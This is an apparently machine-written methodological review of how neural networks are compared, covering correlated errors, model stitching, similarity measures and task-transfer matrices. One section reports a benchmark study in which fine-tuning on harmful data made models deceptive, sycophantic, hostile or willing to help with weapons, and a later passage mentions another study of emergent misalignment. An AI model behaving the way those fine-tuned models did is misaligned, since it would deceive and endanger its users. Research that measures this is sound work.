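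Correlated errors also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, though including weaker models would also lower the vote's accuracy. It also concludes that the models collectively know the answers to the 98.4% of questions that at least one model got right. That conclusion is too strong, since at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

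*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Error correlations need careful interpretation because every forecaster faces the same outcome. If the error is the forecast minus the outcome, two models that always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even though their forecasts contain no information. Comparing the forecasts with each other as well as with the outcomes would help separate shared caution from shared misjudgement.

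### Behaviour profiles

An overall rate of bad behaviour can hide differences between networks, just as accuracy can. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. To measure it, they usually ask the model a small set of questions and report a single number, the share of its answers that a judge model rates as misaligned.

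Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (invented facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 models. They tested these on up to 3,202 items, leaving out any item whose subject matched the fine-tuning data, and two judge models scored the answers.

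If a behaviour occurs at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its shift is (r′ − r)/(1 − r). A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the behaviour now occurs every time. The eight shifts form the model's profile. The profiles for a given starting model make up a task-transfer matrix, with one row per fine-tuning dataset and one column per behaviour. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned a control on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no shift, so the content of the answers caused the shifts, rather than fine-tuning itself.

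The usual single rate, based on eight questions, correlated well with the average shift (rank correlation 0.84) but was much less informative about which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The median of each pair's largest difference was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when Domingues and colleagues scored the same model on different samples of items. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, yet their discrimination score shifted by 0.18.

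The formula for the shift exaggerates some of these differences. Deception produced the largest disagreement in 63% of the pairs that differed by more than 0.20. Before fine-tuning, the models showed deception on 46% to 70% of items, which left so little room for an increase that a shift of 0.20 corresponds to a rise of only 6 to 11 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues ran each fine-tuning only once, so they can't tell how much a profile would change with a different random seed. The finding that profiles can differ even when rates are equal is probably robust, but the exact size of those differences is less certain.

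### Model stitching

Researchers can also test whether one network can use another's representation. In model stitching, they feed the output of network A's early layers into network B's late layers through a small map. They freeze both networks and train only the map, using labelled examples of the task. If the joined network is about as accurate as B, the two networks count as compatible at the layers where they were joined. The map is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same weighted sums of channels at every position in an image. It can therefore undo a reordering or linear mixing of neurons but can do little else.

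*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) traces stitching to Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak reported that networks trained on the same task under different settings could be stitched together with minimal loss, which suggested that all successful networks learn functionally similar representations. Bansal and colleagues expected that two networks of the same design could not be stitched this way if their internal representations were very different.

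Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *Model Stitching*, where they found that late layers of one small image classifier could feed into much earlier layers of another and still give high accuracy. By a late layer, a network has mostly finished classifying the image, while an early layer normally receives little more than edges and textures, so the two should not be interchangeable. The researchers suggested that the map between the layers was producing some other input that happened to make the second network give the right answers.

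Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) raised this suspicion as a direct objection in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They began with images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour, so either colour or shape was enough to classify an image. Network A had learned to use colour and ignore shape, and network B had learned the reverse. The stitched network nevertheless did better than B alone at all five layers where they tested joining the two.

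In two further experiments, Smith and colleagues ruled out the possibility that this result arose because A might still pass on information about shape that it doesn't use. They first joined a network trained on plain patches of colour to one trained on greyscale digits, training and testing the map on the colour patches alone. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task, although the inputs contained no digits. They then replaced A's representations with 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one per class. This noise was also fully compatible with the digit network. They report similar results with larger networks, including a successful stitch between an ImageNet classifier and a network that recognises birdsong.

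This works because the map is trained. Just before the final readout, for example, a linear map can send ten linearly independent class averages to any ten points, including points that B classifies as the digits 0 to 9. A successful stitch shows that A's layer separates the classes and that the map can make B give the right answers, but not that A and B respond to the same features of the input. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a map that would have worked.

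The experiments with colour patches and noise depart from the original method, which trains and tests the map on B's own task. Smith and colleagues made this change to remove any information that B could have expected. In their first experiment, they kept to the original method and still joined networks that relied on different cues, so the objection doesn't depend on this change.

*How not to Stitch* recommends fitting the map to match the two networks' representations directly instead of training it on the task. This is a stricter test because the map has to reproduce B's activations. Given noise grouped by class, the map could at best reproduce B's average activation for each class. But at a late layer, those averages may be enough for B to answer correctly, so accuracy alone could still be misleading.

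*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) replies to this objection. It attributes the false matches to ordinary stitching's failure to test what each network ignores, such as colour or shape in the digit example. The paper adds a test of backward compatibility to the usual forward one. It also compares the stitched network's full output probabilities with B's on every item, a stricter test than comparing accuracies. Even this comparison depends on the inputs. When colour and digit always go together, a network that uses colour and one that uses shape will give nearly the same answers, but they would differ on an image of a 7 on the background colour for 3.

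### Which geometric measures track behaviour

Networks' answers to individual items can also serve as a standard for judging the geometric measures. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models using 9 measures of representational similarity and 10 behavioural metrics on 20 datasets. Some datasets altered familiar images, for example by reducing them to silhouettes, and others introduced new tasks such as recognising flowers. For each dataset, the team trained a linear readout on every network's representations, mostly taken from the layer before the original readout. The behavioural metrics compared the readouts' answers on unseen images, using measures such as error consistency, correlations between output scores, and comparisons of which classes the models confused.

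Each measure gave a table of similarities between models, and Bo and colleagues correlated each geometric table with the average behavioural table. The mean correlations were 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for ridge regression and 0.22 for canonical correlation. Even the best measure accounts for only about half the variance in behavioural similarity, although the behaviour came from linear readouts of the representations being compared, which favours a close relation. The behavioural metrics correlated more strongly with one another (0.85 on average) than the geometric measures did (0.58).

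Bo and colleagues attribute the weak result for ridge regression to its flexibility, which lets it predict the activations of untrained networks from those of trained ones with high scores. Procrustes, CKA and RSA compare the overall arrangement of inputs and separate trained from untrained networks much more clearly. The behavioural metrics also separate the two groups well, but most barely distinguish convolutional networks from transformers.

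The ranking of measures may depend heavily on the untrained networks. Bo and colleagues included untrained versions of four designs. If these untrained networks are four of the 19 models, 60 of the 171 pairs compare a trained network with an untrained one. A measure could score well by separating the two groups even if it barely distinguished trained networks from one another. Repeating the analysis on the trained networks alone would show whether the ranking holds.

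Yellapragada (2020), in *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, trained image classifiers of seven designs on CIFAR-100 and found a rank correlation of −0.75 between CKA and the divergence of their outputs. Networks with higher CKA therefore tended to have more similar outputs, even with no untrained networks in the comparison, although many pairs with the same CKA differed in how far their outputs diverged. Yellapragada also built an extreme case by putting two readouts on the same frozen network and training one to tell cats from dogs and the other with the labels swapped. CKA between the frozen features was 0.99, while the outputs had a rank correlation of −0.95.

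## How a task-transfer matrix is built and read

The comparisons above use finished networks, whereas a task-transfer matrix requires new training. Researchers build one in five steps:

1. Fix a starting network and a list of tasks.
2. Train a separate copy of the network on each source task, with the same settings and ideally the same number of examples.
3. Measure every copy on every target task, using examples that no copy saw in training. Some designs first give each copy a little training on the target.
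4. Subtract a baseline, which is the score on the same target without the source training.
5. Normalise the differences, because a change of 0.1 may be large for one target and small for another.

The baseline has to match the copy in everything except the source training. Suppose a network scores 60% on a target task at the start and 66% after training on ten target examples. A copy that trains on the source task first and then on the same ten examples scores 70%, so the source training added 4 points. Subtracting the starting score instead would give 10 points, which includes the 6 points gained from the target examples alone.

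### What the copy carries over

In some studies the copy stays frozen and gets only a new readout for the target, so the score, like that of a linear probe, shows how easily the target's answers can be read from the source's representation. (A probe-transfer matrix goes further and reuses the trained readout itself on other datasets.)

Other studies fine-tune all the weights on the source and then briefly on the target. This measures whether the source provides a good starting point for learning the target. A source can score well even if its representation doesn't yet contain the answers, as long as a little more training produces them.

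A third design uses no target training, so the score measures how source training changes abilities the network already had. It suits language models, which can attempt most tasks from instructions alone. But the score depends on how the model answers as well as what it can do. A model that has learned to reply in one word may fail a maths problem it could have solved by writing out the steps. Many of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

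The designs can give different results for the same pair. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares networks pretrained on brain-wave recordings with identical networks that start from random weights. On one dataset, a pretrained network scored 0.29 lower than its randomly initialized counterpart after full fine-tuning. With frozen weights and a new readout, it scored no worse than the counterpart. The pretrained representation was therefore usable, and the drop in score appeared only when training changed the weights.

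### A normalised distance between tasks

One way to normalise transfer is to compare the source with the target's own training data:

d(A,B) = 1 − (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L₂).

L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the three terms are all losses on task B:

- L₀ is the loss of the starting network, with no fine-tuning.
- L₁ is the loss after fine-tuning on A and then on Bs, a small set of examples of B.
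- L₂ is the loss after fine-tuning on B throughout, for the same number of steps.

Suppose these losses are 2.0, 1.4 and 1.0. Training on A and then Bs lowers the loss by 0.6, and training on B throughout lowers it by 1.0, so d is 1 − 0.6/1.0 = 0.4. A distance of 0 means A was as good as B's own data, 1 means the copy ended no better than the starting network, and anything above 1 means it ended worse. Swapping A and B generally changes the result, so d isn't a distance in the strict mathematical sense.

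The formula wrongly attributes the effect of Bs to A. If training on Bs alone brings the loss down to 1.5, a source that has no effect gets a distance of 0.5 instead of 1. Replacing L₀ with the loss after training on Bs alone fixes this. The distance then becomes 1 − (1.5 − 1.4)/(1.5 − 1.0) = 0.8, so A is much less useful than it first appeared.

Dividing by a small number makes the distance sensitive to random variation. If training on B lowers the loss on B only from 1.05 to 1.00, random variation of 0.02 in the middle term changes the distance by 0.4.

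The distance can also be negative, since the target's own data aren't always the best training for it. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) trained models to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, and measured performance after training on another dataset as a percentage of performance after training on the target's own data. For one target, this averaged 141% with one type of model and 104% with another. The paper suggests that the target's training examples represented its test examples poorly.

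The same idea has variants that don't fine-tune the network:

- **In context.** Put examples of A in the prompt, ask for B, and compute 1 − (p₁ − p₀) / (p₂ − p₀). Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies on B with no examples in the prompt, with examples of A and with examples of B. This needs no training, but it measures only what the network can pick up from a prompt.
- **In pretraining.** Train networks from scratch with B's data removed, with both A's and B's removed, and with nothing removed. If the losses on B are 1.1, 1.5 and 1.0, removing B alone costs 0.1 and removing both costs 0.5. The ratio, 0.2, is low because A can largely stand in for B. An unrelated A would give a ratio of 1. This ratio already behaves like a distance, so one shouldn't subtract it from 1. The obvious drawback is the cost of repeated pretraining.
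- **By influence.** Estimate how much each training example affects the network's outputs on A, do the same for B, and take the cosine distance between the two lists. This asks whether the two tasks depend on the same training data. It is symmetric, so it can't show that A helps B more than B helps A.

### Taskonomy

Zamir and colleagues used frozen representations. Of their 26 vision tasks, 22 served as targets and the other four, including colouring greyscale images and solving jigsaws, only as sources. Every source network had the same 50-layer encoder, and every readout had two convolutional layers. All the networks trained on the same photographs of indoor scenes, each labelled for every task, so differences between sources couldn't come from their images.

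The losses weren't comparable across targets, since an error in depth and an error in scene classification have different units. Rescaling each target's losses to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't solve this, because the quality of the output can improve at different rates as the loss falls. Zamir and colleagues therefore used only the order of the sources. For each target they did the following:

1. For every pair of sources, find the share of test images on which the first did better than the second.
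2. Keep each share between 0.001 and 0.999, and divide it by the share on which the second did better.
3. Arrange these ratios in a matrix, take its principal eigenvector, and scale the entries to sum to 1. Each entry is one source's score.

Suppose source A beats source B on twice as many test images as B beats A, B beats C by the same ratio, and A beats C four to one. The scores are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. With the same win ratios, the scores would be the same even if all three sources were worse than no source training, because the procedure compares sources only with each other. It also ignores the size of each win. A separate measure, Gain, adds a baseline by giving the share of test images on which a transfer beats a network trained from scratch on the same data as the readout.

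The taxonomy required about 3,000 readouts, including many that combined several sources, and took 47,886 GPU-hours, or about five and a half years on a single GPU. Dwivedi and Roig turned to RSA partly to avoid this much computation. When Zamir and colleagues grouped tasks by how well they transferred to each target, the resulting tree separated 2D, 3D, geometric and semantic tasks.

Varying the readouts' training data 16-fold and the size of the networks 4-fold also left the transfers the method selected almost unchanged. The ranking of sources also predicted results on other photographs, with rank correlations of 0.86 for classifying scenes and 0.82 for classifying objects. These tests support the ranking more than the exact values in the matrix, since the selection can stay the same while many cells change.

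### Transfer between language tasks

*Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (Vu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports transfer among 33 language tasks, 11 each in classification or regression, question answering, and labelling the words of a sentence. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of BERT, an early transformer, first on a source task and then on a target task. Their transfer score is the relative gain (p′ − p)/p, where p is the target-task score after training on the target alone and p′ is the score after training on the source first.

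They repeated this with full datasets, with only 1,000 target examples, and with 1,000 examples of each task. They averaged 20 runs for the smaller datasets because fine-tuning BERT on little data is unstable. The best source from the target's own class of tasks raised the score by an average of 5.4% with full datasets and 47.0% when only the target was limited to 1,000 examples.

Those averages measure relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 30 counts as 50%, while a rise from 80 to 90 counts as 12.5%. The same number of points therefore looks larger when the target has little data and a low starting score. Picking the best of ten sources for each target also favours lucky runs. Even so, the gap between 5.4% and 47.0% is large enough that transfer very probably helps more when target data are scarce.

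The size of the source dataset mattered less than earlier work had suggested. The two largest classification datasets, with 393,000 and 570,000 examples, were the best sources for seven of the 11 classification targets when all the target data was used, but for only four when the target data was limited to 1,000 examples. A set of 7,000 sentence pairs rated for similarity was a better source than either of them for recognising paraphrases. Some results were hard to explain, such as why learning parts of speech helped so much on DROP, a question-answering dataset.

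Vu and colleagues also tried to predict the best source by comparing how sensitive each task's loss was to each of BERT's weights. With 1,000 target examples and 32 candidate sources, the predicted ranking placed the true best source about fourth on average for question answering and word labelling, and about eighth for classification.

### Babbage and Davinci

A later experiment compared transfer in two OpenAI models, Babbage and the larger Davinci, on five arithmetic tasks and three sets of trivia-style questions about translation, science and faith. For each of the 64 source-target pairs, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 200 examples of the source task and then 10 of the target task. They then subtracted the score of a baseline fine-tuned on the same 10 target examples, which differed only in lacking the source training.

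The tasks formed visible groups of arithmetic, trivia and translation, but transfer between two tasks was often stronger in one direction. In both models, training on addition helped subtraction much more than training on subtraction helped addition. Training on translation helped with questions about faith, but training on those questions had no effect on translation or made it worse. In Davinci, training on arithmetic expressions that mixed only addition and multiplication helped subtraction a great deal, but training on subtraction did not help with the expressions.

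Almost every source raised the score on the faith target in both models. When a whole column is positive, the shared cause is probably something about the target. For instance, ten examples may have been too few to teach the models the expected form of answer, in which case almost any practice at answering questions would help.

On a range of tasks, Babbage gained more from source training than Davinci did. The researchers took this as a sign that the ability to generalise grows more slowly with model size than specific skills do. Readers objected that Davinci probably started with higher scores and so had less room to improve. A larger model also learns more from the ten target examples, which leaves less for source training to add.

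Suppose Babbage rises from 10% to 40% and Davinci from 80% to 95%. Babbage gains twice as many points, but it closes only a third of its gap to a perfect score, while Davinci closes three quarters. The ranking of the two models depends on the normalisation, so the experiment doesn't establish that larger models generalise less.

### Reading rows and columns

In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) mapped transfer across tasks and languages. They fine-tuned seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, on one task in one language at a time. They then tested each fine-tuned model on all the other task-language combinations, without training it on those combinations, and subtracted the score the model had before fine-tuning.

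Training on a task in one language raised scores on the same task in other languages by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but lowered scores on other tasks in the same language by the same average amount. The median change on those other tasks was close to 0, so the average drop comes from a minority of large losses. The table below shows where these losses occur. Each cell gives the average change in percentage points.

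| Source task | Coding | Common sense | Factuality | Social bias | Knowledge | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | – | 0.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Common sense | +0.5 | – | +1.1 | −1.5 | −2.6 | −7.9 |
| Factuality | +0.3 | −0.1 | – | +0.7 | −2.9 | −15.8 |
| Social bias | +0.7 | −0.9 | +0.1 | – | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| Knowledge | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −3.8 | – | −8.9 |
| Maths | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | −1.1 | −2.2 | – |

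Each row shows how training on one source changes the scores on every target, and each column shows how every source changes the scores on one target. Coding scores rose slightly with every source, while maths scores fell with every source, including by 3.2 points when the source was maths in another language. This suggests a problem with how the training affected the model's answers in general, perhaps by discouraging it from writing out its working, and not only a conflict between maths and other subjects.

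Row averages can mislead when one column dominates. Factuality has the worst row average, −3.6, almost entirely because of its effect on maths. Without the maths column, its average is −0.5, slightly better than those of common sense, social bias and knowledge. On the four targets that maths and factuality share, maths is no safer as a source, averaging −0.7 to factuality's −0.5. Dymkiewicz and colleagues call maths a safe source, but its row excludes maths itself, the target that suffers most. Subtracting each column's average before comparing rows would reduce this problem.

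The roles assigned to languages have a similar flaw. Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe Turkish as the clearest hub because it gives and receives the largest gains within a task. But in their list of benchmarks, Turkish appears only in the test of social bias. Training on that test in one language raised scores on it in other languages by 10.5 points on average, far more than the equivalent gain for any other kind of task. The large gains for Turkish may therefore reflect the benchmark more than the language. A fair comparison would use only benchmarks available in all the languages.

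The order of targets by how much they gained from a given source was also only weakly consistent across models. For a typical source, a pair of targets had the same order in two models about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A matrix averaged over models can therefore differ considerably from the matrix of any one model.

### Answer length and class balance

To find what the sources have in common, researchers can look for a few patterns that summarise the matrix. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on each of nine datasets and tested the results on ten. They standardised every column and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that account for most of the variance. The first four components explained about 75% of the variance, and Krishna and colleagues labelled them reasoning,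 sentiment, language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers.

The 75% figure is weak evidence for four underlying abilities. The analysis had only 11 rows, one for each of the nine fine-tuned models and two others. Four components would explain roughly 80% of the variance in a table of random numbers with 11 rows and 10 columns. The component labels are also imprecise, because the reasoning component includes sentiment in reviews from the shopping site Flipkart.

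Krishna and colleagues' study of individual cells is more informative. Training on code raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 9.4 points, while training on Goat, a set of arithmetic exercises, raised it by only 3.6. They point out that the code examples are closer in length to GSM8K's worked solutions, whereas Goat's answers are short. Code differs from arithmetic exercises in other ways too, so a cleaner test would compare training on the same maths problems with short solutions and with long ones.

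A direct test of class balance compared the original Flipkart reviews, about 81% of which are positive, with a version in which half are negative. A model trained on the original scored 77.2% on film reviews, and one trained on the rebalanced set scored 57.8%. Changing the mix of labels lowered the transfer score by 19 points, even though the subject and the task stayed the same.

The balance of correct answers in the target task also matters. Always answering "positive" would score 81.2% on Flipkart, so much of the rise from 63.6% to 83.9% after training on toxic comments may not reflect a transfer of skill. Training on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, lowered accuracy on Flipkart to 5.9%. "Neutral" is a possible answer in both tasks and is correct for 4.9% of the reviews, so the model may simply have kept answering "neutral". Comparing accuracy with the score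 for always giving the most common answer would reveal many such cases.

### Asymmetry and negative cells

In most of these matrices, each task has its own dataset, so a strong cell may reflect shared subject matter or style. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, removed much of the difference between datasets by generating eight types of task from the same 110 papers on the control of movement. They trained models on mixtures of task types, always with 6,000 examples in total and never including the target. They used a regression to estimate how accuracy on the target changed when one source replaced an average source.

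For Qwen3-32B, using definitions as the source task raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts by 5.3 points, while using those questions as the source lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. The approximate 95% error ranges for both effects excluded zero. The two directions differed clearly in 14 of the 28 task pairs, and in 3 pairs one direction was clearly positive and the other clearly negative. In a second model family, these counts were 13 and 4. The correlation between the matrix and its mirror image was about 0.3 in both cases. A symmetric matrix would give 1, though noise also lowers the correlation.

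A negative cell here means that the source is worse than the average source, though it may still be better than no training. In *Donors and Recipients*, a negative cell means that fine-tuning made the model worse. Two matrices with different baselines can therefore give opposite signs for the same pair without contradicting each other. Siboni and Rostami also estimated the effect of adding a source to a mixture of fixed size. Adding the questions that combine facts lowered accuracy on definitions by an estimated 1.9 points, although part of that loss may come from removing other examples to make room for them.

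The maps for the two model families correlated at 0.88, much closer agreement than Dymkiewicz and colleagues found between models. The controlled training budget, the many runs behind each estimate, and the single body of text probably all help.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also separated task from subject, in a study of emergent misalignment. Its 12 datasets paired each of three subjects (medicine, sport and finance) with each of four kinds of task, such as giving advice and summarising. Outside the diagonal, transfer was strongest between datasets that shared a kind of task, not a subject. Sorting the rows and columns by task, and then separately by subject, makes such a pattern easy to see as blocks of high values.

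The task-transfer table also contains a loop that no symmetric score can reproduce. Social bias transfers better to coding than factuality does, coding transfers better to factuality than social bias does, and factuality transfers better to social bias than coding does. The margins are 0.5, 2.0 and 0.7 points respectively, so some may be noise.

Differences in headroom, or how much a target task can improve, can exaggerate asymmetry. In the matrix of Krishna and colleagues, training on code raised the maths score by 9.4 points, while training on maths lowered the code score by 1.1. But direct training raised maths by 35 points and code by 8. Training on code therefore gave maths 27% of the gain from direct training, a weaker effect than the raw figure suggests, and the 1.1-point loss on code is small enough to be due to chance.

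### What distorts the cells

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, propose measuring headroom, the improvement that ten times as much target data would bring, before looking for transfer. On one language benchmark, headroom averaged only 0.02, and none of 14 methods for reusing a source network produced a gain distinguishable from noise. A row of zeros on a benchmark with so little headroom is weak evidence that the tasks are unrelated.

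Transfer has less room to improve accuracy as the target task's training set grows. For one numerical reasoning task, accuracy rose from 0.397 with 10 target examples to 0.588 with 500. Adding data from well-chosen other tasks to the 10 examples raised accuracy by 0.066, about as much as 10 more target examples would have. This gain shrank as the number of target examples increased, so a matrix built with 10 target examples can look quite different from one built with 500, even for the same network and tasks.

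Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that starting scores accounted for only 2% to 5% of the variance in transfer, so ceilings can't explain most of the overall pattern in their data. Ceilings could still distort the few cells with very high starting scores, because those cells would barely affect a single straight line fitted to thousands of cells.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too high for one source, training may damage the network and make the source look harmful. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* reran its clearest loss at three learning rates, using the same rates for the pretrained network and its random twin. The losses were 0.12, 0.18 and 0.29, so the direction stayed the same but the size varied more than twofold. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used one learning rate for every model and task, so some of their negative cells might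 be closer to zero with better settings.

Random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples, add further noise. In the brain-wave study, 23 of 30 comparisons showed a positive average gain, but only 5 of these exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only the seed produced about twice as much variance as the choice of test items. The error bars that papers usually report reflect only the choice of test items, so they leave out the larger source of noise.

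Krishna and colleagues' results show how large the differences between runs can be. In their main matrix, the model trained on Amazon reviews scored 13.0% on GSM8K, up from 9.8% for the original model. In a separate test of the effect of wrong labels, the model trained on correctly labelled Amazon reviews scored 3.3% on GSM8K, a loss instead of a gain, though the two runs may have used different settings.

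Noise matters most when comparing the two directions of transfer. If each score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, a transfer score, which is the difference between two scores, has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The difference between the A-to-B and B-to-A transfer scores involves four scores and has a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging each score over five seeds would reduce that to 0.9 points.

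The baseline needs at least as many runs as the sources do. Every cell in a column subtracts the same baseline, so one baseline run that performs poorly by chance makes every source appear to help. Unlike noise in the separate cells, this error doesn't average out across the column.

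## Writing hypotheses as predicted matrices

Many of the patterns in the previous section, such as the hub languages and the reasoning component, came from looking at finished matrices. This is risky because a matrix with dozens of noisy cells nearly always appears to contain some grouping. A stricter method is to write down in advance the matrix that each rival hypothesis implies and check which one is closest to the measured matrix. Neuroscientists do this with dissimilarity matrices, and it also works for transfer matrices with a few changes.

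### Predicted dissimilarity matrices

A hypothesis about a representation can be written as a matrix of the distances it predicts between every pair of inputs. For example, if a layer encodes only whether a picture shows an animal or a tool, the predicted distance is 0 for two animals or two tools and 1 for an animal and a tool.

Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, compared three such predictions. Their networks saw images of a blurred spot at one of five horizontal and five vertical positions. A context signal determined which of the two positions decided the right answer. With 25 images and two contexts, each network's dissimilarity matrix had 50 rows and 1,225 separate distances. The three predicted matrices were:

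- **Grid.** The hidden layer encodes both positions in both contexts.
- **Orthogonal.** In each context the layer keeps only the relevant position, and the two contexts use perpendicular directions.
- **Diagonal.** The layer encodes only the sum of the two positions, which is enough for images that need the same answer in both contexts.

Suppose the positions run from −2 to 2 and the horizontal position is relevant. The squared distance between spots at (2, −2) and (−2, 2) should be 32 under the grid hypothesis, 16 under the orthogonal one and 0 under the diagonal one. For spots at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the predictions are 32, 16 and 32, so this pair can't distinguish the grid hypothesis from the diagonal one. A good input set contains many pairs for which the hypotheses predict different distances.

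Flesch and colleagues trained 50 networks on one rule at a time and 50 on a random mix of both rules. They modified the networks so that the context signal partly carried over from one trial to the next, as they believe it does in people. They then fitted each network's matrix as a weighted sum of the three predictions. The orthogonal prediction fitted best after training on one rule at a time, and the diagonal one after mixed training. The responses of individual neurons were consistent with this. After training on one rule at a time, 41.3% of hidden neurons responded selectively to the relevant position in one of the tasks, whereas after mixed training 99.4% showed no preference for either task.

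Every difference between the predictions was more than 70 times its standard error, mainly because the 50 networks were so similar to one another. A hypothesis can fit reliably better than two others and still fit poorly, so the researcher also needs to know how good a fit was possible.

### Noise ceilings and resampling

A noise ceiling is the best fit that any hypothesis could achieve given the noise in the measurements. In brain studies, researchers estimate it from how much people's matrices differ. They correlate each person's matrix with the average over everyone, which gives an upper bound because the average includes that person's own noise. Correlating each person's matrix with the average over everyone else gives a lower bound.

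A trained network normally produces the same activations each time it receives the same input, so it has little measurement noise of this kind. The variation comes from the random seed used in training, and networks trained from different seeds can take the place of people. If two matrices correlate at r, the lower bound on the noise ceiling is r and the upper bound is √((1 + r)/2). The transfer maps that Siboni and Rostami measured in two model families correlated at 0.88, so the ceiling for a hypothesis that makes one prediction for both families lies between 0.88 and 0.97. A hypothesis whose correlation with the two maps averaged 0.85 would leave little to explain beyond the differences between the families.

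Resampling shows whether one hypothesis reliably fits better than another. The researcher draws a new set of inputs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recomputes both fits, and does this thousands of times. This estimates how much the result depends on the choice of inputs. Resampling people or networks in the same way estimates how much the result depends on which ones were studied.

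Resampling both at once exaggerates the uncertainty because it includes the noise in individual measurements about three times. The variance can be corrected by adding the variances from the two separate resamplings, doubling the sum and subtracting the variance from the joint one. Noise appears once in each separate resampling, so the corrected variance includes it once (2 × (1 + 1) − 3 = 1). Real variation between inputs appears once in its own resampling and once in the joint one, so it is also included once (2 × 1 − 1 = 1).

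When a predicted matrix contains only 0s and 1s, most of its cells are tied. Spearman's rank correlation tends to favour such a matrix over one that makes finer predictions and gets some of them wrong. Averaging the correlation over all ways of breaking the ties removes this advantage.

### An earlier case with transfer

Neuroscience also has a precedent for predicting the shape of a transfer matrix. In the temporal generalization method, which King and Dehaene described in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (2014), a researcher trains a classifier on brain recordings from one moment after a stimulus and tests it at every other moment. The result is a probe-transfer matrix with moments in place of datasets. King and Dehaene set out the patterns that different kinds of brain activity should produce:

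- One state that persists gives a square block, because a classifier trained at any moment works at all the others.
- A chain of different states gives a narrow band along the diagonal.
- A state that fades and later returns gives extra patches away from the diagonal.
- A pattern of activity that reverses gives cells below chance.

Writing out the patterns also makes ambiguities easier to see. For instance, a broad diagonal band could mean that each state lasts for some time, or that brief states occur at slightly different times on different trials.

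### A hypothesis space for transfer

The hypothesis space is the set of predicted matrices that a study compares with its measurements. The set below is a reasonable starting point for transfer between tasks. "Operation" means what the network has to do with its input, such as translate or summarise it.

| Hypothesis | Predicted transfer from one task to another |
|---|---|
| Nothing shared | zero in every off-diagonal cell |
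| Shared subject matter | high if the tasks have the same subject, low otherwise |
| Shared operation | high if the tasks need the same operation, low otherwise |
| One general factor | the source's strength times the target's sensitivity |
| Tree of tasks | higher the closer the tasks' nearest common branching point |
| One-way prerequisites | high in one direction, low in the other |
| Mixture | a weighted sum of several of these patterns |

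Even if tasks share nothing, the measured cells may not be zero, because training on some source tasks damages the network and some target tasks improve after almost any training. The researcher can allow for this by removing the average level of each row and column and testing only the pattern that remains. This also removes much of any general factor, so the hypothesis that one exists needs to be tested on the original matrix.

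If transfer depends on a single general factor, each cell is the source's strength multiplied by the target's sensitivity, so all rows are proportional. Suppose two sources have strengths 0.8 and 0.4, and two other tasks, used as targets, have sensitivities 0.5 and 0.25. The stronger source's cells are 0.4 and 0.2, and the weaker source's are 0.2 and 0.1. The products of the diagonally opposite cells are equal (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The same equality should hold for any two sources and two other targets, so the hypothesis is easy to reject without estimating any strengths.

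A tree can also be checked using any three tasks. The two lowest of their three transfer scores should be equal, because either two of the tasks share a more recent branching point than either shares with the third, or all three separate at the same point. Tasks that combine several subjects with several operations can't pass this check if both subject and operation matter, because grouping by subject cuts across grouping by operation.

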